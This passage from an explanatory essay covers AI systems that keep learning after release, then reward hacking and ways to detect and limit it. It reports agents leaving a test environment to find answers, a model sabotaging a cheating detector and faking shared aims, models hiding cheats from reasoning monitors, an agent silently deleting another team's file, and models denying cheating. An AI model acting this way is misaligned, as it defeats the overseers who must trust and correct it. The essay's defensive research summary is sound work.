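so the model learns to stay silent when p is below 25%. The policy gradient requires data from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect the data for the next update. This took one and a half to two hours.

The weights did change, and the new model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. The training mainly removed unwanted interruptions, which is useful but isn't evidence of better programming.

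In March 2026 Cursor described similar training for its coding agent, Composer, and said it could produce a new version about every five hours. In a trial, the agent's edits remained in users' code about 2% more often, and users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether users keep an edit is a grounded outcome, unlike the kind of quick approval that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Frequent releases leave less time for safety tests, and the results apply only to the version tested.

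Tencent's Echo updates the model's weights without a reward, by training it to imitate the code that users finally leave in place. The product had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 requests a day. Over five months, the acceptance rate for its suggestions rose by 10 percentage points, but the share of code that the tool wrote rose by only 3 points, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Dong and colleagues also trained the model on examples where the right response was to suggest nothing, which may explain part of the difference. They kept improving their data selection during those months, so the rise reflects their work as well as the users' corrections. They acknowledge that the final code may be a temporary fix that its author regrets.

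### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In an automated laboratory, software proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, and the measurements inform the next proposal. In 2025 a team at MIT used one such system, CRESt, to look for a better fuel-cell catalyst. It tried more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months. The best catalyst produced 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The measured performance served as the reward. A statistical model, updated after each batch, helped choose the next mixtures, while CRESt's language models kept their original weights.

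In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions to find a cheaper way of making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots ran the reactions in six rounds, and GPT-5 read the results of each round before designing the next. The best recipe cost 40% less per gram of protein than the previous record. GPT-5's weights stayed fixed, so it improved the recipe by using the results in its context.

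Periodic Labs, a company founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers with $300 million in funding, plans to use physical experiments as an environment for reinforcement learning. This training would update the model's weights and might teach it to choose better experiments in general.

Automated measurements still need careful interpretation. In 2023 Berkeley's A-Lab reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined its X-ray data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials, partly because the software had misidentified known ones. An agent that learned from those results would have been rewarded for the software's mistakes.

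### Whether slow experiments limit self-improvement

Silver and Sutton suggest that the time physical experiments take may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. Their example is a new drug, which still needs trials that cannot happen overnight.

Simple arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose a research project spends 80% of its time on thinking and 20% on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project goes only five times faster. But AI can also reduce the waiting. Ginkgo's robots ran about 6,000 reactions per round, so the time each round took limited the number of rounds much more than the number of experiments. An agent that chooses better experiments needs fewer rounds, and a good simulator can replace some of them. Waiting limits progress most when the outcome itself is slow to appear. For example, a trial that measures survival after five years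 has to follow patients for five years, however many join.

Slow physical experiments limit self-improvement much less in the usual sense of AI systems designing better AI systems. This work is mainly writing code and training models, which need no physical experiments. Physical limits still apply to building chips, power stations and data centres, but better algorithms can make existing computers more useful. An AI system could therefore become much better at research before the first slow experiment finishes. Competition may also push people to skip slow tests, so a legal requirement to complete a drug trial is a more dependable limit than the trial's length.

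### Consent and privacy

A stream is useful to an agent because it covers much of a person's life, which also makes it sensitive. Sleep and heart-rate records can reveal an illness or a pregnancy. The stream also includes information about people who never agreed to share it, such as a partner or a colleague whose emails the agent reads.

Companies differ in what they ask users to accept. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their conversations. It keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and normally 30 days if they don't. Cursor has a privacy mode that keeps a user's code out of training. Echo's developers filter out passwords and personal information, and say that data from live sessions need rigorous anonymisation. A stream of data is hard to anonymise, since a few months of someone's movements can identify them without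 a name.

When someone withdraws consent, the company can easily delete an experience kept in a note or a stored record. But once training has spread the information across billions of weights, the company may have to return to an earlier version of the model and retrain it without that information. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so deleting the original records may not be enough.

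Agreeing to share data is also different from agreeing to take part in an experiment. Someone who lets an assistant read their sleep records may not expect it to give them worse advice on some nights to see what happens. Medical researchers have to explain a trial to participants and let them leave it, and a developer whose agent tries out different health advice on people should do the same.

Oak Lab's 20-watt target might eventually allow an agent to learn on the user's own device and keep the records there. But each copy would learn different things, and the developer could not check what any of them had learned without looking at the private data.

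## Finding and limiting reward exploitation

An agent that keeps learning keeps finding new ways to raise its reward, and some of them don't advance its developer's goal. Researchers call this reward exploitation, reward hacking or specification gaming. The simulated cyclist that collected its bonus by riding in circles was an early example. A more serious one came in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

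### Why the reward and the goal separate

Suppose a company rewards a customer-support agent for every request it closes. The agent can close a request by solving the customer's problem, or by marking it as closed while the problem remains. Let a solved request be worth 1 to the company and a false closure cost it 1. For every 100 requests, training might go like this:

| Stage of training | Solved | Falsely closed | Reward | Value to the company |
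|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Early | 60 | 2 | 62 | 58 |
| Middle | 70 | 8 | 78 | **62** |
| Late | 72 | 18 | 90 | 54 |
| End | 70 | 30 | **100** | 40 |

At first, the value to the company rises with the reward because the agent is mostly learning to solve more problems. By the middle of training, it can solve nearly all the problems it ever will, and further gains in reward come from false closures. By the end, the reward is two and a half times its starting value, but the company is no better off.

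Training moves the agent's weights in the direction ∇R, which raises the reward R fastest. A small step in that direction changes the true value V by an amount proportional to

∇R · ∇V

This product is positive while the same changes to the policy raise both the reward and V. It falls to zero when V peaks and is negative afterwards. The developer usually can't calculate ∇V, since anyone who could measure V easily would have used it as the reward. The reward keeps rising on both sides of the peak, so tracking it doesn't show when V starts to fall.

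Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised answers against the small ones. One way of doing this was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. The large model's score then followed

d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak, but did not remove it.

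Designing the reward more carefully can't rule out reward exploitation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved in 2022 that if two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The proof considers the set of all possible policies, including those that act partly at random. Whether training leads to the harmful change depends on the agent's starting policy and how far training moves the agent from it.

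### A right reward and a wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully past it to the right-hand end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin.

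A developer can tell the two faults apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. The support agent's reward is faulty because it gives a false closure a score of 1. In CoinRun, running past the coin scores 0, so the reward is fine and the fault lies in what the agent learned.

The remedies differ too. A stricter check that the agent has the coin would have changed nothing in CoinRun, because during training the agent always had the coin when it reached the end. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of training levels made the failure much less common. An agent that kept learning after release would also correct itself, because running past coins would no longer earn a reward. This is an advantage of the long streams of experience that Silver and Sutton propose, provided the agent's mistakes do little harm while it learns.

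### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A faulty reward can teach an agent worse behavior than exploiting that one fault, as Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models and knew to be exploitable.

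As the model learned to cheat, its scores rose on every test of broader misbehaviour, even though its training had not rewarded that misbehaviour. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried in 12% of attempts to make the tool less effective.

After safety training on ordinary chat requests, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent. Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. Telling the model this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated in over 99% of attempts. The researchers think that a model that cheats against instructions learns to associate itself with misconduct in general, and that permission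 breaks this association.

MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately made cheating likely, so their results don't measure how often ordinary training has this effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a reproduction with openly available models and environments. Those models cheated consistently but showed wider misbehaviour in only some tests. Developers should therefore expect cheating wherever an environment allows it, and test for possible broader misbehaviour in agent tasks as well as chats.

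### Penalising what a model writes

Reasoning models often write that they are about to take a shortcut, so a second model that reads their reasoning can catch many of these shortcuts. Developers might also want to penalise the model for what it wrote. Google did this by accident in a training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Google described the result in October 2026, in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* and in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

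During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the number of cheats grew by the same 26%, every 100 cheats at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned cheats would have concluded that cheating had fallen by about 10%, when it had risen by 26%.

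In a comparable run, Google shielded the reasoning from the penalty, and the model kept mentioning cheats about as often as before. The penalty is therefore probably why the model in the other run stopped mentioning them. That run was small and produced no released model, so the same mistake in a large run might have a bigger or smaller effect. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

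Leaving a model's reasoning unpenalized may not be enough to stop it from hiding its cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models learned to conceal cheating even though the penalty applied only to their final actions. The models also concealed it on tasks they had not trained on.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

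Vaid studies what happens when agents can see one another's work. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to try to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Most agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

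Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Most of the difference came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team members who did not receive it, 4 of 68 cheated.

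Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would produce many cheats in the same team without any copying, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

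Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Agents whose honest solutions keep failing can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat, which may explain why so many copied it.

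Agents kept cheating when they moved to a new problem with an empty record. On that problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on having the whole earlier conversation in context.

Vaid then placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted". Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate was only 12% after three rounds. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. In a separate experiment with teams,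 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labelled "accepted" in the record.

These agents' weights did not change, and every task contained a test that no honest solution could pass. The result still matters for training, because developers often train on attempts that a checker has accepted. If agents share files during those attempts, others can copy a cheat that the checker accepts, and the next update will make all of these cheats more likely. Nobody has yet measured whether this produces lasting misbehaviour.

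### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of reward exploitation. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone.

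| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large suggest that developers have a lot of control over the problem, but the rates depend on the test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

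A low cheating rate can also mean that a model recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a deliberate temptation to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, but it fits OpenAI's broader finding that its models are reasoning more about feedback and oversight, in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests.

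### Checks a trainer can run

The most useful check during training is a held-out verifier, a second set of tests that never affects the reward. If the pass rate on the training tests rises from 60% to 90% while the rate on the held-out tests stays at 58%, the agent has probably learned to satisfy only the training tests. Someone other than the author of the training tests should write the second set, because one person tends to overlook the same things twice. This can nearly double the work of writing tests. The held-out set also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps choosing versions of the agent by their score on it, because this favours agents that happen to exploit it.

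Held-out tests miss whatever nobody thought to test, so a person should also read some of the attempts, especially the highest-scoring ones, where exploitation is most common. If 5% of these high-scoring attempts involve cheating, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If only 0.5% do, the sample has to be about 600 for the same chance. It also helps to read a few attempts with ordinary scores for comparison.

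Finding cheating takes more work when attempts are long. Meta's HackBench is a set of 169 recordings of research agents that cheated. A typical recording has more than a million characters, about as many as two novels, and an average of 264 commands. Usually only one command is the cheat, as Yang (2026) reports in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*.

Meta asked leading models to find the cheating commands and scored them by

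F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged commands that really were cheating and R is the share of cheating commands that the model flagged. Claude Opus 5 did best with 64.9%, and all but one of the others scored below 53%. A model with P and R both at 65% would miss a third of the cheats, and a third of its accusations would be false. It can still save a human reader a great deal of time by suggesting where to look, but it can't certify that a recording is clean. In 128 of the recordings Meta had inserted the cheat artificially, so results on natural ones may differ.

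Researchers can also get reliable labels by planting weaknesses in the tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) modifies an established set of programming tasks to include detectable opportunities to cheat, so a program, rather than a human reader or a model judge, can identify an agent that takes one. This measures only how the agent treats planted weaknesses, though, and peralice's result suggests that a capable agent may treat an obvious trap differently from an accidental flaw.

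The remaining check is to compare the reward with an outcome that the agent has little chance to influence. The support company could telephone some customers two weeks after the agent closed their requests. Midway through training, 8 of every 78 closures are false, so a sample of 50 would contain about five false closures, rising to about 15 by the end. Fifty calls would expose a problem that does not show in the reward at all. The main drawback is the two-week delay, and for an outcome such as a patient's long-term health, the delay may be years.

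All these checks should start early and run at every stage of training, so that if the reward stops reflecting the outcome, the developer can return to the version from just before that happened. A developer who checks only the finished agent may have to start training again.

### Stronger verifiers and limits on training

When a check finds a fault in the verifier, the developer can fix it. This addresses the cause of the cheating, and in Anthropic's study preventing the cheating also prevented the misbehaviour that followed. But fixing verifiers requires experts to examine each task, and every new task can bring new faults. The developer should also run the verifier where the agent cannot change it, which is fairly easy for software tests and much harder for a sensor in a factory.

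A fix should leave the agent an honest alternative to cheating. In Vaid's experiments, an agent could report the faulty test, but reporting it did not get the agent's work accepted. If training rewards a correct report of a broken task as much as a solution, an agent that meets an impossible test has less to gain from cheating. The developer then has to verify the reports, or the agent may learn to report every difficult task as broken.

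Developers can also limit how far training goes. One option is to stop when held-out results stop improving. Another is a KL penalty for drifting from the starting policy, as in RLHF:

adjusted reward = R − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the size of the penalty. Neither method requires the developer to know what the agent might exploit. Both also hold back good new solutions because they can't distinguish them from new exploits. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the true score an agent could reach at a given distance from its starting policy, so it worked much like stopping training early.

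A worse side effect of the KL penalty may be that it makes the model's stated reasoning misleading. In the open-model reproduction of Anthropic's study, models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Models trained without it showed more of the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that honest-sounding reasoning is close to what the original model would have written, so it incurs less of the penalty, while cheating in the code still earns the reward. Developers who use a KL penalty should therefore put less trust in what the model writes about its own work.

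### Approving steps without rewarding their distant effects

MONA, which Google DeepMind published in January 2025, is aimed at cheating that takes several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training makes an action more probable if it leads to reward at any later time. MONA breaks this link:

- ordinary training judges action aₜ by rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …
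- MONA judges it by rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is an overseer's approval of the step. The overseer considers whether the action looks like a good move in the long run, but what later happens does not change the score.

One of DeepMind's experiments asked a language model to write tests for a program and then write a program that passed them. Suppose thorough tests lead to a 60% chance of passing and weak ones to a 100% chance. The overseer slightly prefers the thorough tests, and gives them 0.6 against 0.4. With γ = 1, the scores for the first step are:

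| Choice of tests | Later reward only | Approval plus later reward | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.6 | 1.2 | **0.6** |
| Weak | **1.0** | **1.4** | 0.4 |

Adding approval to the ordinary reward does not help here, because the later benefit of weak tests outweighs it. MONA does not count that later benefit, so even a mild overseer preference against weak tests is enough to discourage them.

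In the experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while the quality of its programs fell. With MONA, the quality did not fall in this way. In another experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push a single box into a hole while monitored by a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes, whereas the MONA agent pushed in only one, as intended. These were small experiments designed to contain a multi-step exploit, and they don't show how MONA would perform over thousands of steps.

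MONA limits what an agent can learn from interaction, because the overseer, either a person or a model imitating one, judges each action before seeing its consequences. If an early move looks pointless but proves valuable fifty steps later, the agent can't learn it unless the overseer sees its merit in advance. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits within a single step, and it needs an overseer's score for every step. It suits work in which people can judge a plan well and a hidden exploit would be dangerous, such as managing a company's accounts. It would restrict learning too much in a search through chemical compounds in a sealed laboratory.

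### Whether grounded rewards are safer than ratings

Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards because human prejudgement limits what an agent can discover. Whether grounded rewards are safer than human prejudgement is a separate question that depends on what the agent can access.

An agent rewarded by human ratings can gain by flattering or deceiving the rater, as in the GPT-4o episode. If the reward is measured instead, the agent can gain by tampering with the measurement, but the developer can put the test suite on a separate computer and give the agent no means of changing it. A rater's opinion can't be isolated from the agent in this way. Tampering also tends to leave a trace, such as an altered file, which makes it easier to detect than flattery that satisfies the user. For short tasks with an isolated verifier, a grounded reward is usually safer than human ratings.

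The advantage shrinks as an agent's work extends into the world. A chatbot that learns from ratings only needs to produce text, which a person can read before acting on it. An agent that learns from profit or crop yields has to send messages, spend money or operate machines, and those abilities also let it affect the measurement. It can also manipulate the people who produce a grounded signal. For example, an agent rewarded for lower reported pain could earn that reward by treating the patient or by persuading them to report less pain.

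Long-term goals make tampering more worthwhile. Suppose an agent loses 5 points of reward by taking time from its work to prepare to falsify a measurement, then gains 0.1 points a day from the false reading. It would be 2 points behind after a month but 31.5 points ahead after a year. The same agent with the same reward therefore becomes more dangerous when it is trained to maximize reward over a longer period. MONA removes this long-term incentive.

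Long-term goals also give people fewer useful chances to intervene, a risk that Silver and Sutton acknowledge. A supervisor who sees a sales agent lose money for three months can't easily tell whether it is investing or failing. When people rate an agent's answers instead, they can reject a bad answer before it has any effect. Expecting users' complaints to correct the reward in time depends on the assumptions that Byrnes disputes.

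An agent's plans may also become harder to see if agents move away from reasoning in human language, as Silver and Sutton expect. A reward based only on outcomes gives an agent no reason to keep its reasoning readable. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model does some of its reasoning outside the written chain of thought. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, said he was "extremely concerned". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), his colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that later models might reason almost entirely out of sight. Astra appears to make only limited use of the technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving the ability to monitor reasoning is a core goal of the company's research.

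Human ratings don't solve this problem, since people who rate a model's reasoning can teach it to write what they like to read, much as a model trained with Google's penalty learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Human judgement may therefore be safest outside the reward. A developer can train an agent on outcomes from an isolated verifier and have people rate a sample of its work and read its reasoning, without using their judgements in training. The agent then has no direct incentive to flatter the raters, and the developer can investigate cases where they disagree with the verifier. This works only for tasks short enough for a person to review before the consequences become irreversible.

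## Testing whether interaction taught anything new

An agent can raise its score without cheating and still gain no new ability. Suppose a base model repairs a faulty program in 2% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. The agent is now far more useful, but the base model could already find the repair, so training may only have made the agent produce it more often. Silver and Sutton expect more from experience, since they want agents to find strategies that human data lacks.

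### Counting attempts

The usual test gives both models many attempts at each task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The base model in the example has a pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. With 256 attempts and a test suite to pick out one that works, it would almost certainly repair the program. A higher pass@1 is therefore not enough to show a new ability.

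Researchers estimate pass@k by making n attempts, counting the c correct ones, and calculating how many groups of k would include at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models differently when averaged over many tasks. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 tasks 2% of the time, while a trained model solves 60 of them 90% of the time and the other 40 never. With one attempt per task, the trained model averages 54% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per task, the trained model reaches 60% and the base model 99%.

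### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and usually went ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points when each model had 128 attempts per question.

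In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement and barely reduced coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Five other training algorithms gave a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%, so the evidence that training adds no coverage is stronger than the evidence that it always reduces coverage.

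The solved problems also overlapped heavily. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Pass@k can detect a real gain in coverage. When Yue and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on long solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, it beat its base model at every k.

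Lucky guesses inflate pass@k, so a base model could score well even when its reasoning is invalid. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Guessing may exaggerate the base models' coverage in mathematics, but it doesn't explain the overall finding.

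*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the lost coverage. If the base model solves a problem only 1% of the time, most groups of eight attempts contain no success, so training seldom reinforces the rare solution. Updates from other problems also change the weights and can make that solution even rarer. The paper proposes holding the model close to its original behaviour on such problems and training normally on the rest. In a test with 3,000 problems, this preserved rare solutions that ordinary GRPO lost.

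### Longer training and problems the base model never solves

One reply is that Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. NVIDIA's ProRL project, also from 2025, trained a small model for much longer and reported that it learned to solve problems outside the base model's range. A later version, ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps, compared with 450 in the experiment above. *BroRL* (2025) found that after learning stalled under this approach, it resumed when the model made more attempts at each problem. The paper attributes the stall to too little exploration rather than a fundamental limit.

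More attempts at a problem help only if one of them eventually succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that when none does, the model needs some outside help first. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) provides this help by combining the model's own reasoning with expert solutions before reinforcement learning begins.

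An experiment in *CoScale-RL* (2026) shows how far reinforcement learning can raise a low initial success rate. It used one AIME problem, about a 24-sided polygon, that a model with 1.5 billion weights could not solve. Fine-tuning raised the model's success rate to about 2%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to over 80%, using 512 attempts at a time, of which about ten would succeed at first. Fine-tuning supplied nearly all of the gain in pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, but the improvement a user would notice came from reinforcement learning.

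### Combining old skills

A model might also learn something new by combining skills it already has. Suppose it can reverse a word and double every letter, but fails when asked to do one after the other. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied artificial tasks of this type and found that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it had learned separately. This ability also carried over to a different task.

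*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* found something similar in a small artificial language, where the researchers knew all of the model's training data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. This is better evidence of a new ability than a mathematics score, because nobody can list everything a commercial base model was trained on.

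Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They invented arithmetic problems that a model could solve by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result, with each method suited to half the problems. They fine-tuned copies of a small model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, then trained each copy by reinforcement learning on longer problems. The copy that knew both methods learned when to use each and got at least 95% right. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, and neither discovered the other method. Like Yuan and colleagues, they found that reinforcement learning made models better at chaining steps, but they count this as improving a known method rather than inventing a new one.

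A model may learn to combine skills more easily than to invent a method because it starts closer to its first success. If it manages to reverse a word and then double its letters once in a few hundred attempts, it can learn from that success. Inventing a new method may take many unfamiliar steps before the model earns any reward. The safest course for a developer is to include combined tasks in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills was not always enough for combined tasks.

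### Taking the improvement apart

By late 2026, researchers were measuring what made up a model's improvement. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. It splits each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing an answer within the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts.

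With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from models finishing more of their answers. Where the starting models already had enough tokens to finish, the main gain was in reliability, which rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on physics. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved.

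Even some of those problems were not newly learned, because the starting model can fail by chance on a problem it is able to solve. A model with a 31% success rate has a 5% chance of failing eight times in a row. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, mostly by giving the starting model 56 more attempts. Only five turned out to be real differences in physics.

Models trained for more steps did not solve noticeably more new problems, which weakens the case for longer training. On physics, all of ProRL v2's gain at its training limit of 8,000 tokens came from finishing answers. But Yang's definition is strict, because it counts a problem as new only if the starting model finished all eight answers. Counting problems with unfinished answers as unsolved too would credit ProRL v2 with 6.7 points. Most of the starting models had also learned from stronger reasoning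 models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. However, the base and trained models had nearly equal pass@256 scores, 61.6% and 61.4%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's first-choice token only where it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the pass@1 gain.

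Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checked itself, cut pass@1 to 4.5%. The trained model had evidently learned when to make certain choices, not just to use certain words more often. The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems at k = 256, significantly more than the trained model alone, though its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. Training had therefore taught useful choices whose value the trained model's own pass@256 did not show.

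These results suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics has mostly made models more reliable. On long tasks, however, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 95%. On a ten-step task, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 60%, and the base model could still succeed within a few thousand attempts. On a hundred-step task, the trained model succeeds about once in 170 attempts, and the base model about once in 10³⁰. No computer could make that many attempts, so the base model can do the task only in principle, because it gives every possible text some probability.

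Most of these experiments tested single answers to short questions, so they provide little evidence about agents that take hundreds of actions. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer interaction with an environment might produce the new abilities they did not find, and cite Silver and Sutton's essay for the idea.

### Making the comparison fair

When two models get the same number of attempts, one may still use more computation. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's 6,504, so 256 attempts by the trained model used about as many tokens as 512 by the base model. A low token limit can also make a base model look less able than it is. Yang examined problems on which the trained models did better with a limit of 4,000 tokens, scoring 68% against 44% for the starting models. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached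 80%. Yang recommends comparing models at or above the token limit used in training.

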